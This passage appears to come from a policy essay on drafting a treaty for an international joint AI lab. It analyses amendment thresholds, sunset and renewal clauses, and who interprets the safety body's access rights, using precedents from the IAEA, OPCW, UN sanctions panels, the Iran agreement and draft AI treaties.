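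The first has progressed slowly. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) listed 68 acceptances in June 2025, when 120 were needed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* lists 70, including Niger's in December 2025 and Senegal's in April 2026. The United States, Russia, China and India are not on the list.

Governments lost interest in the amendment more than they rejected it. Of the 70 acceptances, 41 came by the end of 2004, and only ten have come since the start of 2015. At the recent rate, the remaining fifty would take more than half a century. The Director General has raised the matter in bilateral meetings, the Agency has offered help with legislation, and the General Conference has repeatedly encouraged members to accept. Doing nothing has the same effect as refusing, so the states that have not accepted do not need to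 explain why.

The rule can be satisfied. Three earlier amendments passed under the same procedure and came into force in 1963, 1973 and 1989, according to the foreword to the Statute on the UN-Oceans website. The Agency had fewer members then, so two-thirds was a smaller number. A change to the Board is also unusually contentious, because it affects who has a seat. But the amendment on whether the Agency budgets for one year or two affects nobody's security, and it has not come into force either.

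Eight ratifications out of twelve would be far easier to collect than 120, but a joint lab might still train several generations of models before one parliament found time to vote. If the safety body discovered that it needed access to something the treaty did not mention, such as the notes that AI agents leave for each other between tasks, a ratification rule could delay that access until all those models had been trained.

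### Widening by an easier vote than narrowing

The drafter can avoid part of this drawback by making access easier to widen than to narrow. Under such a one-way rule, the Council could widen access through a regulation passed by simple majority, while narrowing it would require a treaty amendment that all twelve members accept. If each member independently had an even chance of voting for or against, an extension would pass 38.7 per cent of the time and a restriction 0.02 per cent. The treaty would set the minimum access, which the Council could extend without any parliament's approval.

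Such a rule might make members reluctant to extend access, even as an experiment, because they could not take it back. Letting the Council grant extra access for a trial period, after which the safety body returns to what it had before, would help, although a clever majority would then avoid the rule by making every extension a trial. The one-way rule could also block sensible restrictions. If spies were using the examiners' copying rights to steal weights, a single member could block an amendment tightening those rights. That is another reason for the treaty to state from the start the strictest security measures that the lab may impose on examiners.

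A more serious weakness is that someone has to decide whether a change narrows access. Suppose the Council is considering a regulation that gives examiners a live view of the training logs but requires two days' notice before they copy model weights. Its sponsors will call this a net gain, perhaps sincerely, and ask for a simple majority. If the Council can decide by seven votes that a change doesn't narrow access, it can narrow access by seven votes even if the treaty requires unanimity.

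The Havana Charter of 1948, which would have created an International Trade Organization, raised a similar problem because it had two amendment tracks. In the text on Papers Past, the conference of members decides which track an amendment belongs to by two-thirds of those present and voting. The Charter never came into force, so nobody knows how well this rule would have worked. In a joint lab with full attendance, the same rule would lower the real threshold for narrowing access rights from twelve votes to eight and raise the chance of passing from 0.02 per cent to 19.4 per cent.

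Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change is adopted if no party objects. If one does, the conference of all parties decides the matter, including whether the change was technical at all. A joint lab could go further and send any change to the harder procedure as soon as one member objects that it narrows access. That would protect the safety body well against a hostile majority. But a member that disliked inspections could raise the same objection to every extension of access, and the Council would be back to needing unanimity.

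It would be better to let the safety body decide whether a change narrows its access. The Council could use the easier vote only if the body had agreed in writing that the change does not. The body has little reason to misuse this power, since refusing to certify a real extension of its access would only hurt itself. It also could not veto the change, because the Council could still pass it by the harder vote. The obvious risk is that the Council appoints a compliant head who certifies every change.

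A reasoned certificate would make that harder to hide. The safety body would have to send every member a list of what its examiners could obtain before and after the change. The treaty also needs a test that doesn't let gains in one kind of access offset losses in another. A change narrows access if it lets the lab refuse, delay or put conditions on any request the examiners could have made under the old rule. By this test, the two days' notice narrows access, however good the live logs are. The Council could still adopt the logs without the notice by seven votes. An outvoted member that thinks the certificate is wrong should be able to take it to whoever has interpretive authority.

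### Protecting the amendment clause, and its limits

A high voting threshold offers little protection if members can change it with fewer votes. Suppose the treaty requires the votes of all twelve members to narrow access, but only eight to amend the article on voting. Those eight can replace "all members" with "a majority of members", and then narrow access at the next meeting with seven votes. The amendment clause therefore has to apply its highest threshold to itself, to the access article, and to any definition the access article depends on.

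Rules about membership can have the same effect. If the treaty requires "nine votes" and the lab grows to eighteen members, nine is only half. Requiring a fraction of the votes avoids this, but a majority could still admit friendly states until it reached the fraction, or suspend the voting rights of a member that kept objecting. To prevent this, the treaty could require the consent of every founding member, including any whose vote is suspended, before anyone narrows access. That gives each founder a permanent veto, which later members may resent.

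A voting rule can't bind states that are willing to leave. Seven members that can't get twelve votes may withdraw, sign a new treaty among themselves and found another lab with weaker inspections. Something similar has happened in trade, though without ill intent. As Scher and colleagues recall, states replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 with the Marrakesh agreement of 1994, which kept the old trade rules but put them under a new institution, the World Trade Organization.

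The treaty can still make leaving expensive by keeping the weights, chips and training records with the old lab, and by preserving the safety body's access throughout a notice period of, say, twelve months. Seven rich governments could still start again, but going by Petropoulos and colleagues' estimate for their own lab, this would cost tens of billions of euros. That cost probably limits how much protection any voting threshold can offer. If the treaty made even reasonable changes impossible, more members would come to think leaving was worth the cost.

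### The MIRI draft: two governments with a veto

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the risks of very advanced AI, published the most detailed draft treaty in this field. Scher and colleagues propose to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by capping the size of training runs. Their treaty would not create a joint lab, but its Coalition Technical Body resembles a safety body because it could examine training code and data under supervision, request checkpoints and order a run to pause.

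Article III places an Executive Council above the technical body. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and it takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus. It appoints the technical body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them. Each Council member can also veto the technical body's decisions. As the article is worded, this veto seems to cover an order to pause a particular training run, so a single government could block the use of a power that the treaty grants.

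Changes to the text fall into three groups:

- Amendments to the articles take effect when the Executive Council reaches consensus. The other parties receive the proposal with an explanation and may submit recommendations of their own, which the Executive Council can ignore. They do not ratify.
- The technical body may change definitions and methods of implementation, but any Executive Council member can veto the change.
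- The Director-General can make urgent changes to the training thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. These last thirty days and then need the Executive Council's approval.

Scher and colleagues say that this makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds or weaken provisions". They have a point if the pressure falls on one government. A US president who wanted to please AI companies would need Beijing's consent, and Chinese leaders would be unlikely to agree to a change that mainly helped American firms. Mutual distrust would provide some of the protection against weakening that other agreements get from having many members.

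However, the draft gives only two governments a veto. If each independently favours a relaxation with probability 0.5, both favour it 25 per cent of the time. With the same probability for each member of the twelve-member Council, a relaxation would pass 38.7 per cent of the time under a seven-vote rule and 19.4 per cent under an eight-vote rule, so the draft falls between the two. If the probability is 0.7, both governments favour a relaxation 49 per cent of the time, almost the same as the pass rate under a nine-vote rule.

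Independence is also a doubtful assumption. Two rivals with large AI industries will often face the same pressure at the same time, for example when a new use of AI promises growth or when a third country starts to catch up. They might also trade a looser threshold for something unrelated at a summit. If they agree, they can rewrite everything, including the inspection powers, and Article XIV gives nobody else a vote. A party that objects can withdraw, but it must give twelve months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

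Major revisions need support only from the parties on the Executive Council, although Scher and colleagues write in their notes on Article XIV that such revisions "require substantial support from the parties". The council can expand, and each new member would add a veto. If five members each have an independent 0.5 chance of agreeing, the chance of consensus falls to about 3 per cent. But the two original members would have to agree to share their power, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that the council may "perhaps ultimately" consist of the same two. There is a respectable reason for keeping the council small. AI changes quickly, and Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is most flexible when few parties must consent to a change.

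The veto works badly when the technical body needs to tighten a rule. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the calculations used in training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as algorithms and data improve, developers can produce a more capable model with the same amount of calculation. A fixed threshold therefore becomes more permissive every year without anyone voting to relax it. If the Director-General lowers the threshold in an emergency, one member's refusal after thirty days restores the old one.

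A one-way rule would reverse this default by keeping urgent restrictions in force unless the Executive Council agreed by consensus to lift them. If each of the two members independently supports an urgent restriction with probability 0.5, it stays in force 25 per cent of the time under the present draft, because both must approve it, and 75 per cent of the time under the reversed rule, because both must reject it. Governments might think this gives one official too much power, though they could still lift the restriction together or agree to recall the Director-General. The treaty would also have to state that urgent changes may only tighten access. Article III mentions a security risk but doesn't specify whether the change must tighten or loosen access, so a Director-General could in theory use it to loosen the limits on defensive research.

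For a joint lab, the equivalent is an urgent extension of access. If a training run behaves strangely, the safety body's head should be able to demand access to an item that no schedule lists yet, and the extension should last until the Council votes to end it.

### Two other draft AI treaties

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the MIRI text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distributes power much more widely. Its Executive Council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. A proposal to amend the main text needs support from at least a third of the parties to be formally considered, and acceptance by every party, with no votes against, to pass. The draft expressly requires an amendment for fundamental changes to voting procedures, so a council majority can't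 lower the thresholds first.

The same article also provides a quicker route. If the Executive Council recommends a proposal, it counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the same mechanism, but only for technical changes to its annexes, while the draft's version seems to apply to amendments of any kind. One attentive government could stop a bad amendment, but it could also pass because every government overlooked it.

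Technical changes are easier still. The Executive Council seeks consensus for 24 hours, then decides by a majority of those present and voting. Since the quorum is ten, six of the fifteen members could raise a training threshold, and none of the great powers would have a veto. Technical rules are harder to relax under the later MIRI draft, because either of its two members can block a change, but the treaty itself is easier to rewrite.

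The draft treaty in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has no amendment clause. The parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, and they promise to negotiate an international agency that would adjust them. The agency could also lift the ban on the largest systems if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build them safely. The draft doesn't specify what majority the agency would need for this, which leaves the treaty's most important vote to later negotiations. A party can leave after six months' notice.

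Under the general law of treaties, parties can agree to amend a treaty that has no amendment clause, but the amendment does not bind a party that stays out of it. That may be tolerable for a compute cap, which each state applies on its own territory. A cap also needs some flexibility. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that proposals commonly expect regular revision of such thresholds, and cites Heim and Koessler, who suggest revising one as often as every couple of months, which is too often for states to ratify each change.

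A treaty can keep an inspection power off the fast track used for changing numbers, but drafters easily put it there. The book's website draft grants challenge inspections in Article X, which is part of the main text that only all the parties together can amend. The same article limits these inspections to twenty a year in any one country and lets the Executive Council change the limit by majority vote. A majority could therefore raise the limit to forty or lower it to one without an amendment. In a joint lab's treaty, the Council should be able to raise such a limit by simple majority but lower it only by the vote needed to narrow the right itself.

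## Sunset clauses and renewals

A voting threshold protects an access right only if removing the right requires a vote. If the text contains an end date, the right can expire without a vote, and the states that want to keep it have to win a majority. Drafters should therefore ask, for every date in the text, what happens if the Council does nothing by then.

| Clause | Example | If the members do nothing |
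|---|---|---|
| A right that expires | Inspectors' daily access to Iran's Natanz enrichment site, for 15 years | The right ends |
| A mandate that needs renewal | The UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea | The body closes |
| A review | Ministers' meetings every two years under the Iran nuclear agreement | Nothing changes |
| A duty to renegotiate | Forethought's draft treaty for an international AI project | It depends on whether the text provides a fallback |

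A review is the least risky option for the safety body, but it also fixes little. For example, under the main text of the Iran agreement, on the German Federal Foreign Office's website, the ministers decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a change.

### The case for time limits

The people who write the first treaty for a joint lab will know less about running one than anyone who later works there. Forethought admits that its plan is "almost certainly off-base in the specifics" and wants to avoid locking in major decisions, so its draft treaty is an interim arrangement. The members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Intelsat, the model for the plan, also began with interim agreements, made in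 1964 and replaced by definitive ones agreed in 1971.

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, explains why states put time limits on agreements. States often can't predict who will gain most from an agreement. If they sign for a limited period, they can learn how it works and then renegotiate. One of her cases is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members had to decide after 25 years how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

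Governments may also accept stronger powers if they know when those powers will end. Iran agreed in 2015 to admit between 130 and 150 designated inspectors and to let them into Natanz every day. It probably would not have accepted this forever, and the agreement's preface describes the limits on Iran's programme as a step towards an ordinary commercial one. In a joint lab, a government might let examiners read engineers' internal messages for the first two training runs, even if it would never agree to this permanently.

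Sunset clauses can also remove bad rules, because supporters of a badly designed restriction on access must justify it again to renew it. The safety body could likewise have to justify itself periodically. Its examiners can be slow, partisan or wrong, and it has less reason to improve if it never has to seek renewal.

These are good arguments for revising rules regularly, but neither they nor Forethought's draft settles what should happen if the members miss the deadline. If the interim terms continued, the United States could keep its 52 per cent of the votes by refusing every new proposal. If they lapsed, any member whose consent was needed could threaten to let the whole project end, including any access rights that depended on the treaty. The timing of the deadline could also cause a dispute, because under the draft an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived.

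### Syria and North Korea

In August 2015 the UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia and the United States both supported it (Sanders-Zakre, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*, 2017). The short mandate probably made it easier for Russia to accept a body that might blame its ally. The Council renewed the mandate for a year in November 2016.

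The next renewal failed. On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed an extension that 11 of the Council's 15 members supported, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Russia left open the possibility of changing its position after seeing the investigators' findings. The investigators then held the Syrian government responsible for a major sarin attack, and on 16 November Russia vetoed a second draft. A rival draft that Russia backed received four of the nine votes it needed.

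Japan made a last attempt the next day, proposing a 30-day extension so that the Council could keep negotiating. Twelve members voted in favour, but Russia vetoed that too, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017) records, and the mandate expired at midnight. The Russian ambassador said he could support an extension only if the Council first corrected fundamental flaws in the investigation.

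The OPCW's own Fact-Finding Mission carried on. In June 2018 it concluded that someone had very likely used chlorine and sarin in the town of Ltamenah, but it had no mandate to say who, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (2018). Later that month, more than seven months after the first mechanism closed, the OPCW's members approved a British-led decision to give the organisation that mandate. The vote was 82 to 24, as SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports. The OPCW (2019) describes the resulting investigation team as an integral part of its Secretariat, with resources in the regular budget. The team still needs money every year, but no single government can end it by vetoing a renewal.

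The North Korea panel lasted longer. The Security Council created it in 2009, with eight experts to help monitor sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The Council renewed it unanimously for 14 years, but on 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed another one-year extension, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining. In the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, the American representative says Russia did so because the panel had begun to report Russia's own violations. Russia's representative called the panel's work biased and trivial. Two weeks later Russia announced plans for its own draft to extend the mandate, but it ended on 30 April, according to Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast*.

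The negotiations before the veto could have weakened the panel even if it had survived. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), China proposed dropping the panel's midterm report and requiring the sanctions committee to endorse the panel's reports before they reached the Council. Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to lapse every year unless the Council renewed them. The United States rejected most of this, but its final draft made the midterm report confidential and offered a review of the sanctions. Opponents of a safety body that needs renewal can likewise ask for less access each time in exchange for their votes.

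Russia's veto left the experts who checked compliance with the sanctions on North Korea without jobs, but the sanctions continued because they had no expiry date. Similarly, if a joint lab's treaty gave the right of access no end date but the safety body had a yearly mandate, the right could remain with nobody to use it.

These two cases exaggerate the danger for a joint lab that votes by majority, because a single member could veto renewal. The renewals that Russia vetoed had the support of at least 73 per cent of the Council, so both would have passed under a two-thirds rule without vetoes. The timing of the vetoes is more worrying, because Russia blocked one body after that body had blamed a Russian ally and the other after it had reported on Russia. A safety body would likewise be most at risk when its work mattered most, just after it had stopped an expensive training run.

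### The cost of frequent renewals

Suppose each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of success. A safety body with a one-year mandate needs nine renewals to reach the end of its tenth year, so its chance of lasting that long is 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent. With a five-year mandate it needs only one renewal, so its chance is 90 per cent. Annual renewals would each need a 98.8 per cent chance of success to match that.

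The comparison slightly favours the five-year mandate, because governments would probably bargain harder over five years than over one. But even if the chance of winning the single vote were only 60 per cent, the five-year mandate would still do better. The safety body also cannot learn much about its chances from past votes. Until the year the North Korea panel's renewal failed, its unbroken record would have suggested a success rate well above 90 per cent.

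### What remained of the access in Iran

The nuclear annex to the 2015 agreement, published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, sets different durations for different access measures. Iran accepted 15 years of daily access at Natanz, 20 years of surveillance of key centrifuge parts and 25 years of monitoring of uranium ore concentrate. Its commitment to modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to send the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, was to last as long as its ordinary safeguards agreement.

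Iran stopped complying long before any of these periods ended. The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran began to suspend its commitments a year later and was meeting none of them by 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In June 2022 Iran removed the equipment the IAEA used to monitor the agreement. The IAEA says it will never be able to restore its continuous record of Iran's centrifuges and their parts.

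The Security Council had endorsed the agreement in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which had its own end date, ten years after the agreement's adoption. The resolution also contained a procedure known as snapback. If a participating state complained of a serious breach, earlier sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that three European states used snapback in 2025, and that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted.

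The parties then disagreed about whether the resolution had ended, which shows that even a fixed end date can need someone to interpret it. China, Iran and Russia called the European move legally flawed and declared all of the resolution's provisions terminated on 18 October 2025, according to the Arms Control Association. In a letter quoted by Iran International, they added that the IAEA head's mandate to report under the resolution was over. But paragraph 9 cancels the planned termination if the old sanctions have returned, and the UN Secretary-General issued another report, *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), that December.

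The older safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, did not depend on the disputed date. In November 2025 the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) stated that the agreement remained in force and that Iran could not suspend it. The Agency also said that Iran could not drop modified Code 3.1 on its own, although Iran had stopped applying it in 2021. That autumn inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant and four facilities in Tehran, despite an Iranian law suspending cooperation. They could not visit the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in June.

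Access then shrank further. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that after the IAEA's Board passed a critical resolution in November, Iran declared that an agreement on resuming inspections was terminated. A year later, the IAEA had inspected only Bushehr in the latest quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026), and Iran still had not accounted for its highly enriched uranium.

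War explains much of this, so Iran is poor evidence about how long access would last inside a laboratory. It does show the value of adding temporary access to a permanent minimum. When the extra measures stopped, the IAEA could still rely on the 1974 agreement, and inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants until days before the bombing began.

### Continuation by default

Snapback put the burden on the states that wanted the sanctions to stay lifted, and a joint lab could similarly put it on those that want access to end.

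If renewing access takes eight of twelve votes, any five members can end it by voting no, abstaining or staying away. If access instead continues until eight members vote to end it, any five can preserve it the same way. The table below shows how often access survives under each rule if members vote independently, as in the earlier model.

| | Renewal needs eight votes | Ending access needs eight votes |
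|---|---|---|
| Each member supports access with probability 0.5 | 19.4% | 80.6% |
| Each member supports access with probability 0.7 | 72.4% | 99.1% |
| The same 0.7, over nine annual votes | 5% | 92% |

The threshold and the governments are the same in both columns. Even with members who usually support the safety body, its access would almost certainly end within ten years if it had to be renewed annually, but would probably last if it continued by default.

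Letting rules continue by default protects access well, but it would also keep bad rules in force. A Council that dislikes hard decisions could leave an obsolete regulation in place for years, much as the IAEA's members have left the 1999 amendments pending. The lab therefore needs some other way to keep the details current.

### Details with a date, a right without one

The founding treaty should set no end date for the right of access or the safety body's mandate. The Council regulation that contains the details could set a date, such as three years after adoption, by which the Council must replace or confirm it. The treaty should keep the old regulation in force until a new one takes effect. This provision has to be in the treaty from the start because a Council that can't agree on a renewal may not agree on a short extension either, as Japan's failed proposal for 30 extra days in the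 Syria case shows.

Suppose the regulation requires the lab to deliver a checkpoint within 24 hours, in one of four listed file formats. By the third year, the engineers have stopped using two of the formats. Six months before the renewal date, the safety body, which drafts the access regulation, sends the Council a new list. Some members want a ten-day delivery time in exchange for their votes, and the Council has not decided by the renewal date. The 24-hour rule stays in force, so the members who hoped to use the deadline as leverage have gained nothing.

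The Council might still never update the list. Paragraph 16 of Resolution 2231 offers a useful model, under which certain recommendations from the Iran agreement's Joint Commission counted as approved unless the Security Council rejected them within five working days. A joint lab could let the safety body's draft take effect 90 days after the missed date unless seven members, a simple majority, vote against it. If they do, the old regulation stays in force and the safety body has to submit another draft. This gives examiners some power to write their own rules, and a careless Council could let through a weak security measure. The Council should be able to stop such a measure within 90 days, provided the safety body sends every member a list of the changes.

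A true expiry date suits access beyond the treaty's minimum. The Council might let examiners read internal messages for two years, for example, and then decide whether the benefit justified the intrusion. If it failed to agree, the examiners would lose access to the messages but keep access to checkpoints, logs and staff.

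## Deciding who interprets the access clause

Suppose the founding treaty entitles the safety body to "obtain and test" any saved state of a model, and changing those words requires the agreement of all twelve member states. An examiner asks for a checkpoint in order to retrain a copy and look for hidden abilities. The Director-General replies that retraining doesn't count as testing, because testing means putting questions to a model and retraining makes a new one. If that reply is final, the safety body loses one of its best methods without a vote by any member state.

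Letting the Council interpret the access clause may not help much, because a simple majority could then narrow the right, even though amending it takes all twelve members.

### When the inspected department's lawyers decide

Large US government departments have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who reports to the head of the department and to Congress. The Inspector General Act of 1978 entitled them to "all records" relating to the programmes they review. But the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, objected to giving the department's inspector general the contents of wiretaps, evidence from grand juries, and consumer credit information from security investigations.

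The question went to the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch and is itself part of the Justice Department. In *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015), the office concluded that the secrecy statutes allowed disclosure in most cases, but not where a review had little or no connection with law enforcement or counterintelligence. In those cases, it reasoned, the words "all records" did not give the inspector general access, because a general right of access does not override specific, carefully drawn prohibitions unless Congress has clearly indicated that it should.

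Lawyers often read statutes this way, and the FBI had reason to be careful, since a court can punish unlawful disclosure of grand jury evidence as contempt. But the department's procedure made access closer to a permission than a right. Horowitz (2015), the inspector general at the time, told the Senate that the procedure required the consent of the Attorney General or the deputy, who could give it only after deciding that his review would help them manage the department. CIGIE (2015), the council of federal inspectors general, also complained to Congress. The "all records" clause covered its other members too, so their departments could make the same argument.

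Restoring the inspector general's access took about six years. The inspector general's office sent its first memorandum on the question in December 2010. The Justice Department requested an opinion in 2011, withdrew the request, asked again in May 2014 and received an answer fourteen months later. Congress had meanwhile put a condition about access into the 2015 budget law, but the Office of Legal Counsel decided that this did not override the secrecy statutes either. The Office accepted in *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* (2016) that a condition in the next year's budget law did override them, but only until the end of that fiscal year.

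Congress amended the Act itself in 2016. Inspectors general now have access "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless a statute expressly mentions the inspector general and limits that access. A special procedure applies to grand jury material.

A joint lab's treaty could include a similar provision from the start. The access right would override the lab's other rules, including those on secrecy and data protection, unless a rule names the safety body and the members adopted it by the vote needed to narrow access. The members could still protect a particular secret, but nobody could narrow access through a general security manual written for other people. The treaty would also have to bar the host state from applying its secrecy laws against the safety body's examiners, because the lab's rules alone can't override national law.

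The lab's legal counsel, who works for the Director-General, can advise on what the access clause means. The treaty should state that this advice does not bind the safety body.

### A court that took three and a half years

In 1999 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU gave a new anti-fraud office, OLAF, the right to immediate and unannounced access to any information held by bodies that the European Community treaties had created. That October the European Central Bank adopted a decision that made its internal audit directorate responsible for fraud investigations. The bank set up an outside committee to supervise the directorate and told staff to report fraud to either the directorate or the committee. The European Court of Justice observed in its *Judgment of the Court of 10 July 2003* (2003) that the bank had copied much of OLAF's system in other respects, but that its decision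 did not mention OLAF's powers.

The European Commission sued to annul the decision. The bank argued that the phrase "bodies, offices and agencies" was imprecise and could exclude a body with its own budget. It also argued that the treaty guaranteed its independence, that it already had enough auditors, and that its work required secrecy. It conceded that investigators were extremely unlikely to put pressure on its decision-makers, but thought even the appearance of outside influence could unsettle financial markets.

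The court rejected all of this. The treaty had established the bank, so the regulation covered it. Its independence protected the tasks that the treaty gave it, such as monetary policy, but did not exempt it from every other rule. The judges accepted that the bank's internal rules could take account of sensitive information. But the bank had to show that each restriction was necessary, and the judges did not believe that such restrictions could keep OLAF away from most of its documents, so they annulled the decision. The European Court of Justice announced in *Judgments of the Court of Justice in Cases C-11/00 and C-15/00* (2003) that it had also annulled a similar, unpublished decision by the European Investment Bank.

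This is about as clear a victory as an overseer can expect. But the Commission filed its case on 14 January 2000, and the judgment came 1,273 days later. In that time, a developer could complete fifty consecutive training runs of twenty-five days each.

The bank also kept some control afterwards. The European Central Bank (2004) adopted new rules which accepted that OLAF's powers covered all the bank's tasks, but made its Executive Board the channel for especially sensitive information. Under the later rules of the European Central Bank (2016), the board decides whether OLAF may see certain material on banking supervision, banknote security and recent monetary policy decisions. It must weigh the seriousness of the suspicion and give reasons for a refusal. OLAF may investigate the board's own members, and the article on sensitive information makes no exception for such cases. The European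 Central Bank (2026) did not change that article in its latest amendments.

These rules include a time limit worth copying. The board may provisionally withhold equally sensitive information of a kind not on the list, but for at most six months. OLAF then gets access unless the bank's Governing Council has added that kind of information to the list. So the bank can't keep the information secret by leaving the question open, although six months would be far too long for a joint lab.

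### Two readings of one rule in Iran

Iran and the IAEA have disagreed for almost two decades over modified Code 3.1, the early-notification rule for new nuclear facilities in the Subsidiary Arrangements to Iran's safeguards agreement. Under the older version, Iran had to send design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran accepted the modified version in 2003, then announced in March 2007 that it was suspending it.

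The difference became important in 2009, when the world learned that Iran was building an enrichment plant near Qom. No nuclear material had arrived there, so Iran could claim that under the older rule it was not late in reporting the plant. Carnegie Endowment (2009) argued that Iran was in breach whenever construction began. If Iran had started the plant before March 2007, as the United States alleged, it had broken the newer rule while still accepting that it was bound by it. If it started later, it was still bound because it could not change the arrangements alone. The IAEA cited Article 39 of the safeguards agreement, which lets the two sides change the arrangements jointly, and said that the agreement contained no mechanism for suspending them.

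Iran has defended itself by claiming that the modified rule did not apply because its parliament had never ratified it, and in 2011 an Iranian official called the rule "merely a suggestion", as South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1* recounts. After suspending the rule again in 2021, Iran argued in a note circulated by the IAEA that it had only ended a voluntary measure under the 2015 nuclear agreement, and was entitled to do so once the United States had left.

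The IAEA seems to have the better legal case. The two sides can change technical rules without ratification so that changes are quick, but this doesn't mean that one side can make them alone. However, the IAEA is a party to the dispute, and Iran has never accepted its reading. Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council passed resolutions requiring Iran to apply a specific provision of the arrangements, but Iran did not comply with most of their demands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

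The IAEA's model agreement provides for binding arbitration of most disputes about its meaning, but neither Iran nor the IAEA is known to have used arbitration in their dispute over Code 3.1. A ruling might not have changed Iran's behaviour, but one would be easier to enforce inside a joint lab, because the lab controls its own servers.

### When the member states decide

The members of an international organisation often interpret its treaty themselves. In June 2018, the OPCW's members gave it the mandate to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. Supporters could point to Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets the conference of all parties decide matters within the Convention's scope, including the powers of the organisation's Secretariat. Opponents argued that the Convention gave the organisation no such function and that only an amendment could add it.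 Russia also complained that the organisation had no right to evaluate the work of the earlier UN investigators in Syria, according to the Russian Embassy in Nepal's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018).

The proposal passed because it was treated as an interpretation rather than an amendment. A single vote against would have defeated an amendment, and 24 parties voted no. As an ordinary decision, the proposal needed a two-thirds majority, which it easily reached, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* (2018) reports. The 82 supporters were 77 per cent of those who voted yes or no. SIPRI also counts 26 abstentions. If these had counted as votes, support would have been 62 per cent and the proposal would have failed. The 82 were also fewer than half of the Convention's 193 parties.

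The decision took effect quickly. The conference wanted a report on its first steps within 30 days, and the OPCW's *Initial Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2018) appeared on the thirtieth day. This was a good result for anyone who wants chemical attacks investigated properly. When training methods change, a joint lab's Council could similarly extend the safety body's access if two-thirds of its members interpret the text as granting a power it does not mention. However, the same majority could also restrict access by reading an exception into the text.

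The treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) explicitly gives the members' representatives authority to interpret it. Under Article XXIX, the Executive Board decides disputes about what the treaty means. A member can appeal within three months to the Board of Governors, where a committee considers the question. The committee's decision stands unless governors with 85 per cent of the votes overrule it. While the appeal is pending, the Fund may act on the Executive Board's interpretation.

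This is quick and keeps confidential financial data inside the Fund. It also makes some sense when the dispute is between the institution and one member, because most of the other members have no direct stake in it. In a joint lab, however, the typical dispute would be between the safety body and a project that all twelve governments are paying for. An appeal would also be of little use if management could refuse access until the appeal was decided.

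The joint lab's Council should therefore be able to adopt a binding interpretation of the access clause by ordinary vote only if the safety body certifies that the interpretation does not narrow its access. Any other dispute about the clause should go to somebody outside the Council.

### Arbitrators and the International Court of Justice

Outsiders can correct an organisation's reading of its own treaty, but usually slowly. In January 1959 the assembly of a new shipping organisation, now called the International Maritime Organization, elected a safety committee. The treaty required at least eight of the committee's fourteen members to be the "largest ship-owning nations". Liberia and Panama ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage, but the assembly passed over both, largely because foreigners owned most of their ships. The majority argued that the word "elected" in the treaty gave them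 a choice. The assembly then asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. In June 1960 the judges found, by nine votes to five, that the assembly had broken the treaty, and the assembly replaced the committee in 1961.

A joint lab could not simply copy this arrangement. The UN Charter reserves requests for advisory opinions for UN organs and specialised agencies with the General Assembly's authorisation, and the IAEA has a similar right. The opinions are binding only if states have agreed in advance to treat them that way. Unless the treaty requires a request, the majority that misread the rule would also have to be willing to make one. The International Court of Justice has fifteen judges from fifteen countries and sits in public by default, so governments would hesitate to send it training logs.

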